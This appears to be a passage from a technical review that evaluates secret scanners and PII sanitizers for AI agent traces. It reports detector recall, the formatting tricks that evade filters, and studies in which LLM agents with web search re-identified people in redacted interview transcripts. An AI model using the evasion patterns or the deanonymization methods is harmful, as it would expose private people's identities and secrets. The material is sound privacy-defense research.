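Gorijala built SecretSifter, the scanner that came first in the test. The November paper also acknowledges that he developed several of SecretSifter's detection categories knowing which types of credential this organization used, and that those types dominate the test. He gave four of the rival scanners six extra rules for the most common formats in the data, but they had no comparable tuning. With those rules, the best of the four showed no statistically significant difference from SecretSifter on credentials stored as plain text. SecretSifter's remaining lead came largely from 37 encrypted settings whose decryption key was in the same code.

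The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The September paper says that the four rivals ran with the extra rules, while the November paper says that every scanner ran with its default settings, yet each rival has exactly the same number of hits and false alarms in both. At least one description is almost certainly wrong, because the September paper also reports that the rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6% on a subset of 129 credentials. In the same paper, SecretSifter finds 189 credentials in the breakdown by type but only 151 in the total. Gorijala explains that some credentials have more than one label, but the sizes of the types add up to exactly 194, so no credential can have been counted twice.

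The papers are therefore better evidence that scanners miss a lot in unfamiliar material than that any one product is the best. The September paper's main finding is that all nine scanners missed 27 credentials (13.9%), which only the analyst found by reading. Its own comparisons imply that the scanners missed 43, or 22%. No rival found anything that SecretSifter missed, so the nine together found only the 151 credentials that SecretSifter found. The 13.9% leaves out 16 that Claude had found while helping to build the answer key.

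### Privacy Filter beyond its headline score

The 98% recall that OpenAI reports for Privacy Filter comes from a benchmark of mostly personal details. On the credentials in CredData, OpenAI reports 96.5% recall and 75% precision. Both figures count tokens. A private key can run to hundreds of tokens and a password to two or three, so the filter could miss many short passwords and still score well. When OpenAI required the filter to mark each credential from its first character to its last, its F1 score was only 62%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

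F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Some of the errors that lower the score are harmless, such as masking a quotation mark along with the key, but others may leave part of a key visible.

The filter also depends heavily on nearby words. OpenAI generated about 1,200 English examples for each of three conditions: with a clue such as "my home landline number" before the value, with the clue after it, and with no clue. Recall for some of the types was:

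| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight types | 86% | 71% | 58% |

These results matter for agents because commands often print a value with no explanation. A password alone on a line of output has nothing before or after it to show that it is a password, and the filter missed nearly two-thirds of such secrets.

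In another test, recall fell as the distance grew between an account number and the clue that identified it. The text first said that "marigold" would stand for an account number, then gave the number much later beside the word "marigold". OpenAI suggests that the training data had too few examples of this kind. An agent trace could easily contain one, for instance if the agent reads a file that explains a nickname at the start of a session and uses the nickname an hour later.

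OpenAI also tested the filter on unusual formatting. Extra spaces reduced recall to 63%, numbers spelled out as words to 67%, and spelling with the phonetic alphabet to 69%. Replacing the dot in an address with the word "dot" had little effect, with recall at 98%. With line breaks, recall was 81% but precision fell to 45%, because the filter mistook pieces of broken web addresses for people's names. The samples are small, from 24 to 270 examples per format. Some of these formats can occur without an attacker, since terminals and chat programs wrap long lines automatically.

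The evidence for other languages conflicts. On OpenAI's synthetic examples in 13 languages, recall ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese. In a separate test where the clue came before the value, eleven languages scored between 72% and 82%, compared with 96% for English. But the model card elsewhere lists 86% for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

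In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) got far worse results from an independent test on 32 benchmarks. For names in news and encyclopedia text, the filter's F1 was 40% in English, 4% in Persian and 3% in Ukrainian. Many of those names probably belong to public figures, whom the filter is meant to leave alone. This could lower the scores in every language, but it doesn't explain why English scored ten times as high as Persian. Differences in alphabet don't fully explain the gap either, since Italian scored only 5%.

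Uppala's results for personal data in English also varied widely. The filter's recall was 85% on a benchmark from the same publisher as the one OpenAI used, 82% on medical questions and 49% on financial documents, where it missed details such as employers' names. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from 2024, reached 95% on the medical questions. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 63% recall for the filter on the 100 examples that come with the software, where foreign addresses were the largest source of misses. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), by the developers of a competing detector, reports recall on legal and medical text of 64% to 67% for the filter and 68% to 72% for their own model.

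### Why one detector gets many scores

Part of this spread comes from how the benchmarks are labeled. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had a language model relabel two standard benchmarks under stricter written definitions. One benchmark had originally labeled the string in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When they scored the same detector output against both sets of labels, their own model's recall for Social Security numbers was 92% with the new labels and 24% with the old ones.

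Neither figure is definitive. Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to check a sample of disputed labels from that benchmark, and the new labels were preferred about 70% of the time. But Hsu and Berlin work for Cisco and trained their model on labels made in the same way, so the new labels favor it. Still, a buyer who sees "92% recall" in a brochure needs to know what the testers counted as a Social Security number.

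Measured recall also depends on the scoring rule. *PIIBench* (2026), a benchmark merged from several datasets, counts a detection as correct only if it has the right type and exactly the right boundaries. Microsoft's Presidio, which relies mainly on patterns and a conventional name detector, had 12.7% recall under this rule, which is stricter than most sanitization requires. If a detector masks "Dr Miriam Okafor" when the answer key lists only "Miriam Okafor", the benchmark counts a miss even though the name is hidden.

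An average score can also hide which kinds of details a detector misses. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, grades personal details by sensitivity. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found just 2% of partial details and 7% of disguised ones. The comparison strongly suggests that language models are better at finding details without a fixed format, though even the better model missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive ones. The boundary of the "most sensitive" group is doubtful, since agreement about the grades was only slightly better than chance.

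### Misses against false alarms

Most detectors give each candidate a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more real items but also more harmless ones. The rarer the real items are, the larger the share of these extra flags that are false alarms.

Suppose Tarnwick General's agents send 100,000 messages, and 100 of them contain a passport number. A detector with 95% recall that wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages produces 95 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If a lower threshold raises recall to 99% but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, the detector finds four more passport numbers but also raises about 900 more false alarms. Hsu and Berlin used the 0.1% limit for this reason. Before measuring recall, they set each detector's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them for any type of data.

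People who have to deal with the alerts push for scanners that raise fewer false alarms. The 2023 comparison by Basak and colleagues cites an older warning that too many false alarms can be as bad as missing every secret, because people stop using the tool. It also cites a survey at one company where developers bypassed their scanner's alerts because so many were false. To reduce false alarms, ggshield excludes HTML files, and Grafana's sanitizer applies its looser rules to only some parts of a trace.

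TruffleHog has a mode that sends each suspected key to the service it belongs to and reports only the keys that work. In the 2023 test, this mode raised precision from 6% to 90% and cut the number of alerts from about 91,000 to 611. It also cut the number of real secrets reported from 5,426 to roughly 550. Many of the dropped secrets were probably old keys that no longer worked, which a developer can reasonably ignore. But the mode also drops a working key if TruffleHog can't reach the service when it checks.

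Sanitizers are under similar pressure even though they don't send alerts. An engineer who needs a commit code will complain if the sanitizer masks it, but usually nobody notices a password left in a log. A team that adjusts its sanitizer in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it miss more sensitive data. No study here measured this in agent products, and some tools still tend to mark too much. In Uppala's medical test, about two-thirds of what Privacy Filter marked was not in the answer key.

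### How misses add up

Even a good detector becomes unreliable over a long session. If it finds each secret with probability *r*, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* secrets escapes is:

1 − *r*ⁿ

An intruder may need only one missed secret. If a scanner has 95% recall and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 secrets is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 98% recall the chance is still 33%, and reducing it to 10% requires recall of about 99.5%.

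However, it is a poor assumption that misses are independent, because scanners tend to find nearly all secrets in one format and none in another. In Gorijala's September test, TruffleHog found all 11 JSON Web Tokens, a common type of login token, but none of the 54 keys for Microsoft's API gateway. Suppose a scanner misses the 5% of secrets that are in certain formats and finds all the rest. Its recall is still 95%, but the risk of missing a secret now depends on how many formats a session contains.

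| The session's 20 secrets | Sessions with an escape | Average number of secrets that escape in those sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64% | 1.6 |
| Four formats, five secrets each | 19% | 5.4 |
| One format | 5% | 20 |

The average is one escaped secret per session in every row. Clustering makes leaks rarer and bigger.

It also makes average recall a bad guide for any particular company. An agent that deploys the same software every day uses the same kinds of key each time. If the scanner has rules for all those formats, the company may never have a leak, but if it lacks a rule for one of them, it misses that kind of key in every session, however high its average recall.

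Adding a second scanner helps less than the formula implies, because the rules missing from one scanner are often missing from others too. In the September test, 22% of credentials escaped all nine scanners, compared with the roughly 4% expected if the scanners had missed credentials independently.

Clustered misses are easy to fix once someone knows about them, as TruffleHog's gain from six extra rules shows. To look for them, a company can make dummy secrets in each format its agents use, run them through the sanitizer and check which ones get through. It would have to repeat the test whenever an agent gets access to a new service.

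## Experiments: how much can be inferred from sanitized text

An inference test counts the facts that an attacker, usually a language model, works out from the sanitized text. A sanitizer with high recall can still do badly on this test.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Kim et al., 2026) measured both how many identifiers were masked and how much could still be inferred in 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A detector built for such judgments masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92% of the quasi-identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the masked judgments and tried to work out facts such as the age, sex, nationality and occupation of everyone mentioned, and only 33% of those facts stayed hidden.

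Higher recall did not always mean better protection. A small Llama model, prompted to redact personal details, masked less of the labeled text than the detector did (89% against 94%) but kept more of the facts hidden (40% against 33%). It probably also removed some revealing words that nobody had labeled.

The 33% is a poor measure of how easily a stranger could find these people, because it gives a person's sex the same weight as their name. The judgments are also public, so the attacking model may have been trained on some of them.

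### How RAT-Bench measures risk

*RAT-Bench*, which researchers at Imperial College London published in February 2026, avoids giving every detail equal weight.

The team drew 100 people from US census survey records and used nine quasi-identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each person, they chose five of the nine and added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an email address. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting in which the person reveals these details.

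The texts come in three levels of difficulty. A divorced person might say "I am divorced" (plain), "I'm not married any more" (non-standard) or "Things shifted after Amy and I split up" (implied). The implied texts contain no direct identifiers, such as phone numbers, because people rarely hint at them.

Twelve tools sanitized the texts, and GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details from what was left. The score for each text depends on which guesses were right:

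- If the attacker recovers a direct identifier, the risk is 1.
- Otherwise, the risk is the estimated chance of picking the right person out of the US population using the correctly guessed quasi-identifiers. If *n* people fit, this is about 1/*n*.

A risk above 0.2 counts as a successful re-identification because it means fewer than five people fit the description. Some health-data publishers use the same limit for *k*-anonymity.

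### One record through the score

One of the published examples is an invented patient called Connor Mason. Six details count toward his score: his email address, his birth date (26 November 2025), his sex, his home state of Oregon, his birth in the US, and a census category for people who have never married or are under 15. Suppose two invented tools sanitize his appointment:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
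|---|---|---|
| Details masked | All except the email address | Only the email address and birth date |
| Recall | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| What the attacker recovers | The email address | A US-born, unmarried male in Oregon |
| People who fit | 1 | Several hundred thousand |
| Risk | 1 | Almost 0 |

Tool A has much higher recall, but it leaves Connor fully exposed. Its mistake is realistic, because the doctor repeats the email address near the end of the appointment. In another record, a detector called GliNER masked a man's name when he introduced himself but missed it when the chatbot repeated it.

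Recall fails here because it counts every detail equally, even though some details rule out far more people than others. It also ignores combinations, so a tool scores the same for masking a common job as for masking a rare one that, together with other details, identifies someone. Recall on direct identifiers alone is still useful, since a single missed email address can be enough to find someone.

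Connor's record also shows some weaknesses in the benchmark. He would be a newborn, yet he talks about homework and acne. His name is not among the six details, so a tool that hid the email address but left "Connor Mason" in the text would apparently get credit for removing every direct identifier.

The risk estimate looks doubtful as well. The team says it accepted only people whose five quasi-identifiers gave a better than 90% chance of picking out the right person among all Americans. But Oregon has roughly 40,000 births a year, or about 55 boys a day, so the chance for Connor should be nearer 2%. According to the paper's appendix, the team favored people whose details are rare within the census sample. This may explain the discrepancy, because someone can be unique in a small sample and still have dozens of matches in the whole country.

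### How the tools compared

The table shows the percentage of people the attacker re-identified. Some tools are language models that follow one of two published prompts, Anthropic's "PII purifier" or a longer one called Rescriber.

| Tool | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
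| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber prompt | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Scrubadub | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| Textwash | 39% | 55% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| UniNER | 41% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1, Rescriber prompt | 45% | 76% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic prompt | 48% | 64% | 33% |
| GliNER | 67% | 71% | 28% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

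The twelfth tool, TEM, randomly replaces words with similar ones. The attacker re-identified 88% of people from its plain and non-standard texts.

When people stated their details plainly, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from quasi-identifiers. The tools rarely hid more than a fifth of these, except for birth dates, states and race. Non-standard wording made direct identifiers much harder to catch. Azure missed a name spelled out letter by letter, and GPT-4.1 missed a phone number given in words.

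Which column better matches an agent's output depends on the agent's job. An agent that copies rows from a customer database will mostly write details in standard form, while one that summarizes phone calls will encounter many spelled-out names.

Azure had the lowest risk on explicit details partly because it deleted so much. It masked harmless words such as "patient", and in one transcript it turned "None for me" into "N*** for me". GPT-4.1 with the Anthropic prompt left more of the text intact.

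More detailed instructions reduced re-identification from plain details but barely reduced it from implied ones. In a test on 50 people, the team added all 15 types of identifier to the Anthropic prompt. Re-identification fell from 30% to 14% for plain details and from 56% to 42% for non-standard ones, but only from 18% to 16% for implied ones. Anthropic's Clio prompt, which asks for a summary of at most two sentences, reduced the rates to 4%, 4% and 1% respectively. Such a short summary is enough for someone studying what people use chatbots for, but not for an engineer who needs the message itself.

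For implied details, the attacker succeeded 32% of the time with no sanitizer and 28% of the time, on average, with one. The tools had little risk to reduce, because the attacker failed on about two-thirds of the implied texts even when nothing had been removed. A stronger attacker might find much more in the same texts, but the team kept GPT-4.1 in that role because GPT-5 often refused to guess. Each figure in this column rests on 100 people, so small differences mean little. UniNER's 37% is higher than the rate with no sanitizer, probably by chance.

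### Testing the tools in Malaysia

In November 2026, Chew, Yao and colleagues rebuilt *RAT-Bench* for Malaysia in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*. The team includes all four creators of the original benchmark, so the paper extends their work and is not an independent check.

They replaced the US data with an artificial population modeled on Malaysian census records from 2000, and added local identifiers such as tax, pension and national identity numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts in Malaysian English and Bahasa Malaysia, the national language, and also acted as the attacker. The table again shows the percentage of people re-identified.

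| Tool | English, plain | English, non-standard | English, implied | Bahasa Malaysia, plain | Bahasa Malaysia, non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitizer | 100% | 91% | 35% | 100% | 96% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% | 42% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rescriber prompt | 21% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 37% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% | 52% | 28% |
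| UniNER | 54% | 56% | 25% | 51% | 73% |
| TEM | 55% | 69% | 30% | 45% | 76% |
| Scrubadub | 64% | 72% | 11% | 68% | 61% |
| GliNER | 66% | 57% | 2% | 66% | 63% |

Privacy Filter did best on plain English, even though it has no category for occupation, race or marital status. This is probably mostly because it masks birth dates and addresses, the details that most narrow the group of people a text could describe. Its risk more than tripled for non-standard English and reached 83% for non-standard Bahasa Malaysia.

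Presidio's apparently good 28% for non-standard Bahasa Malaysia came with heavy changes to the text. Chew and colleagues measured how much wording each tool preserved using BLEU, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. Presidio averaged 0.17 in Bahasa Malaysia, against 0.92 for Claude Haiku with the Anthropic prompt.

The comparison between the two languages is fairly well controlled because both use the same people, writer and attacker. The result agrees with an earlier test in *RAT-Bench*, where Presidio's risk for plain details rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 24% and 26%.

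Comparing the US with Malaysia is harder, because the population, the identifiers, the writer and the attacker all changed. Presidio, Scrubadub, GliNER and UniNER all did better on non-standard English in the Malaysian test than in the American one, but given those changes, this doesn't show that they suit Malaysia better.

For implied details, Presidio reduced the risk from 35% to 2% in Malaysian English but only from 32% to 30% in the US. The way the researchers prepared the texts may explain the difference. At first the attacker could re-identify only 5% of people from the unsanitized versions, so the team rewrote 61 of the 100 texts by hand to strengthen the clues. If the new clues were mostly names of local places and institutions, a name detector would remove them easily. It would miss a remark such as "it's quieter than it used to be", which in one American text hints at a husband's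 death. Whether a tool can remove implied details seems to depend heavily on the kind of hint the writer used.

### Finding a record through harmless details

Someone who knows a few ordinary facts about a person may be able to find that person's record in a sanitized dataset and read the rest. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and on real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset.

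They used a language model to split each original record into single facts. They gave the attacker three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded so that simple text matching would not work. For each fact, a search tool searched the sanitized dataset for the closest match in meaning, and the attacker chose the record with the most matches. A language model then compared the chosen record with every fact in the original, giving full credit for the same information, half credit for something similar and none for anything unsupported.

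After Azure's tool had sanitized the MedQA records, the attacker's average credit was 74%. This is the source of the paper's claim that Azure failed to protect 74% of the information. The other results help to interpret it:

| What the attacker had | Information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 85% | 69% |
| Records sanitized by Azure | 74% | 67% |
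| Synthetic records | 48% | 61% |
| Differentially private records, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% |
| Differentially private records, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% |
| No records | 20% | 44% |

The last column shows how well a separate language model answered the exam questions using the same records, as a measure of their usefulness. In the bottom row, the attacker had only the three starting facts, and the model had only the question.

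The attacker could score 20% without seeing the dataset and 85% with the unsanitized records. With records sanitized by Azure's tool, it still scored 74%. The tool therefore removed only 11 of the 65 percentage points that the records could add, or about a sixth.

But most of that information was medical, and Azure's tool is meant to remove personal identifiers. By a measure based on Azure's own detector, it had removed 99% of them. The records' usefulness also depended on symptoms and test results, so hiding them all would have pushed the exam score toward 44%. The 74% is a good reason to doubt that removing identifiers makes a medical record safe to publish, but it isn't evidence that the tool failed at its own task.

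The harm depends on whether the attacker finds the right record, which happened 79% of the time with Azure. Some of the starting facts were ones only a doctor would know. When the attacker instead received the first three facts in a record, often the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the success rate fell to 62%. Those facts are closer to what a neighbor might know, but the experiment still assumes the neighbor knows the person is in the dataset.

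The WildChat result is more relevant to agents because the conversations are real. The attacker again recovered 74% after Azure's tool had sanitized them, although it could recover 35% from the starting facts alone.

Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the original records and had it write synthetic ones. On MedQA, the attacker's 48% probably overstates how much private information survived. In one case, the starting facts described a woman who stops mid-sentence and looks at the ceiling as if listening to someone. The search found a synthetic record about a different woman who hears voices, and the scoring counted the hallucinations as a leak, although a reader could have guessed them from the starting facts. On WildChat, the synthetic conversations revealed only 17%, less than the starting facts did.

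The differentially private records did worse than no records at all on both measures, so an attacker or a medical student would have learned more by ignoring them. The formal privacy guarantee explains little of this, because an ε of 1,024 is so large that it guarantees practically nothing. More likely, the noise added in training made the text too muddled to reveal anything. Xin and colleagues tested only one method and note that better ones may keep the text more useful.

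### How far to trust an attacker's score

A language model can guess many facts correctly without reading the text. If it guesses that every American was born in the US, it will usually be right, and anyone who simply counted correct answers would mistake those guesses for leaks.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, subtract such guesses. If the attacker gives the true answer a probability of π before reading the text and *p* afterward, the leakage is:

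(*p* − π) / (1 − π)

with any negative result set to zero. For a person's sex, π might be 0.5. If reading the text raises the probability to 0.8, the leakage is 0.6.

*RAT-Bench* makes no such subtraction, but its risk score limits the problem because details that are easy to guess are usually common, so they barely reduce the number of people who fit. The score has a different bias, because it counts only the attacker's correct guesses. A real attacker doesn't know which guesses are correct and may end up searching for the wrong person.

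A sanitizer can also score well by misleading the attacker. Duong and colleagues built a deliberately bad tool that changed "she" to "he", "wife" to "husband" and so on. It misled the attacker about the patient's sex in 74% of cases on MedQA and got the best privacy score of any tool in the comparison. When they told the attacker the rule, its average confidence in the right answer rose from 25% to 77%. Sanitizers that replace details with realistic fakes could have the same problem if readers can work out how the tool chooses the fakes. Random replacements would be harder to reverse.

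The choice of attacker affects how sanitizers rank less than it affects exact results. When Duong and colleagues changed the attacking model, 124 of 504 comparisons between sanitized texts changed, but only five reversed direction. The other 119 gained or lost statistical significance. Oh and colleagues tried three attackers and got nearly identical rankings. A claim that one tool protects better than another is therefore more reliable than a claim that a tool leaves 44% of people exposed.

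### From benchmark texts to agent messages

That 44% is a poor estimate for ordinary text. *RAT-Bench* selects people with unusual combinations of details and instructs the writing model to reveal every one of them. Few real messages contain a birth date, a race, a marital status, an occupation and a phone number. But its attacker looks only for details on a fixed list and cannot search the web, so it would miss an unusual project name that a search could trace to one person. Attacks such as *AgentDoxx* (2026) add web search to look for a named individual.

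Connor's record shows by arithmetic that recall and risk can move in opposite directions, and the court judgments show a similar mismatch in text not written for a benchmark. The case against relying on recall therefore doesn't depend on these percentages. OpenAI's own tests of Privacy Filter also support the finding that non-standard wording causes more misses. In both the American and Malaysian studies, language models generally removed details more precisely than older detectors. That advantage may be slightly inflated, because GPT-4.1 and Claude models sanitized texts that the same model or a closely related one had written.

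None of these experiments tested an agent's messages. If the attacker from *RAT-Bench* read the sanitized Tarnwick message, it would try to infer the surgeon's sex, occupation and state, but not an illness, a gap in the hospital's cover or a newly installed key. The score would also compare the surgeon with the whole US population, even though the readers who matter most already know where she works.

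A better test would start with messages that agents wrote during ordinary work. Someone who knows the facts behind them would list what an outsider should not learn, including business and security details. The attackers should have different amounts of background knowledge. For example, one could be a stranger with the hospital's staff page and another a colleague who has noticed the absences. They should see whole threads, since they can combine details from separate messages. The researchers should compare the results with what the attackers guess from no messages and from unsanitized ones.

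The test would also have to measure usefulness, or an empty message would score best. *Privasis* (2026) checks whether a private detail is still in the text, whether a model can guess it, and whether the model's guess is close to its guess from the original. Under this strict rule, a sanitizer succeeds on a record only if all the private details pass and everything the user wanted to keep is still there.

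The main obstacle is that real agent messages contain real secrets, so few companies will share them. Researchers could instead invent a company and let agents run its payroll, schedules and software for a few weeks. They would have to let the clues arise from the work, because planting them would repeat the main weakness of existing benchmarks.

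## Experiments: naming the people behind redacted transcripts

Unlike the attacker in *RAT-Bench*, an agent with web search can look people up. It can search for the projects and events mentioned in a redacted transcript and check whether one person fits them all. Five studies have tried this on the same set of real interviews. Their success rates vary from 3.4% to 27%, mostly because the studies divide by different numbers of interviews.

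### Five counts from one dataset

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Its model Claude conducted the interviews, which took 10 to 15 minutes each. Anthropic (2025) recruited the participants through crowdworker platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 scientists. All of them agreed to have their transcripts made public. Before release, the company redacted some details, such as names and publication titles, but left descriptions of what people did and how they did it.

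The scientists were especially at risk of being identified because the interviewer began by asking them to describe a recent research project. If they had published it, a public page described the same project and listed its authors.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had first results within a day of the release. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that 24 of the 125 scientists mentioned published work, and a model with web search tried to find it. The model was very confident about seven matches, and Li confirmed six by hand. The seventh project was probably still under review, though the search found related papers by many of the same authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

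Strictly speaking, Li found six sets of publications, though *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as six identities. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with five authors only narrows the interviewee down to five people.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 and refused or gave up on the other 22. When the team checked the 11 by hand, the academic profiles of two contradicted the transcripts, leaving nine and an estimated precision of 82%. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also searched the scientists' interviews and confirmed the identities of six people. They could not tell whether these were the same six Li had identified, since neither team disclosed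 the names.

Two later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53 in which the evidence pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. *AgentDoxx*, from October 2026, used a stricter rule. Its first pass produced a confident answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of those the model had found the Anthropic dataset online, and in three it had found a business. The team repeated the searches and generally kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Forty-three matches passed. Repeating the searches removes lucky guesses, but a mistake that the model makes every time would still pass.

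| Study | Interviews searched | Matches | Share | What counted as a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 selected scientists | 6 | 25% | A specific publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 selected scientists | 9 | 27% | A named person, judged by hand |
| Ko and colleagues | 125 scientists | 6 | 4.8% | A named person, supported by several clues |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% | One person or a small group |
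| *AgentDoxx* | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% | The same person in repeated searches |

The two high percentages cover only interviews that the researchers picked because the scientists discussed work that might be online. Out of all 125 scientists, Li's six matches are 4.8% and Lermen and colleagues' nine are 7.2%. A post about the latter study, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, gives the result as 9 of 125. The 3.4% is lower still because most of the 1,250 people were not scientists and probably had no publications for an agent to find.

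None of these figures is a general rate for redacted transcripts. The scientists were asked a question that drew out public facts about them, which few agent messages would do. No participant has confirmed a match, so some may be wrong, and a failed search doesn't show that a person is safe. The numbers will also change as the scientists publish more of the projects they described. The five counts aren't fully independent, because Tianshi Li worked on three of them.

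### What the redaction promised

Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested hiding the dataset and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) added that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual.

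The interviewer had also told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Participants could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity, although Li did not survey them about it. The difference matters because some scientists criticized their colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills, or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules.

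Anthropic has said it may publish "de-identified responses" from interviews since March 23, 2026, consistent with the choices participants make during the session. That gives participants more control, but they still have to judge how well de-identification works.

### Tests with known answers

To measure errors properly, researchers need to test on people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts and removed names, personal web addresses and account names, but kept details such as institutions, interests and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%). It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for 86, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each profile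 cost $1 to $4.

Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and they probably mention their jobs and projects more freely. Two smaller tests on Reddit show how much these details matter. The agent identified 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software forum. Many of those seeking advice wrote about their field without naming an employer or a project.

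The researchers expect fewer correct answers on ordinary accounts but see no reason to expect more wrong ones. Even if they are right, precision would fall below 90%. If the agent still named the wrong person for 7.4% of accounts, as it did here, but the right person for only 10%, then out of 1,000 accounts it would name 100 people correctly and 74 incorrectly, a precision of 57%. An attacker could raise the precision by acting only on the agent's most confident answers.

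In another test, people were only somewhat harder to identify when the pool of candidates was much larger. A system received a person's LinkedIn profile and had to find their Hacker News account. With its confidence threshold set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 68% of people among 1,000 candidate accounts and 55% among 89,000.

The amount of text made a larger difference. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to rematch them. At the same 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. For the same reason, a long agent trace is probably riskier than a single message.

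### AgentDoxx

*AgentDoxx* uses the format of the Anthropic interviews, but with interviewees whose identities are known. The team started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people answer questions about their lives and work, and had linked to pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages, and GPT-5.4-mini used them to write an invented interview with each person about using AI at work, which was supposed to hint at direct identifiers without stating them. Two other models flagged problems, and human reviewers removed the identifiers that remained.

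Thirty people tried to tell 50 of the invented interviews from 50 real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. But this tested only their style. The invented interviews may well contain more clues than real ones, because GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to include as many of the collected facts as it naturally could.

The team tested nine models in 15 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model did and whether it could search the web. The five best configurations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards. The five varied far more in speed than in accuracy, averaging between 41 and 258 seconds per interview.

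These scores count an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, even among several wrong ones, but an attacker would have to pick out the right one. For six of the configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were right, compared with 89% to 97% of the names the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker who used only the high-confidence names would therefore find fewer people, but most of the names would be right.

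Like the figures from the real interviews, the 48% is not a reliable general rate, because everyone in the set had chosen to put personal details online and many had public careers, including 128 journalists and 121 filmmakers. Results also varied widely by occupation. Averaged over all configurations, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, research topic and publications usually point to one person, while an actor shares credits with a large cast.

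### Search and memory

Four of the models took the test both with and without web search. Without it, three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, identified 2.8%.

To see what search added, the team checked whether a person's name appeared first in the model's own queries or in the search results. For Kimi K3, the name appeared first in a query in 22.4% of all interviews, so the model was apparently checking a guess. In another 19.1%, the name appeared first in the results, so the model had probably found it by searching. When the team reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people whose names had first appeared in its queries, but only 25% of those whose names had first appeared in the results.

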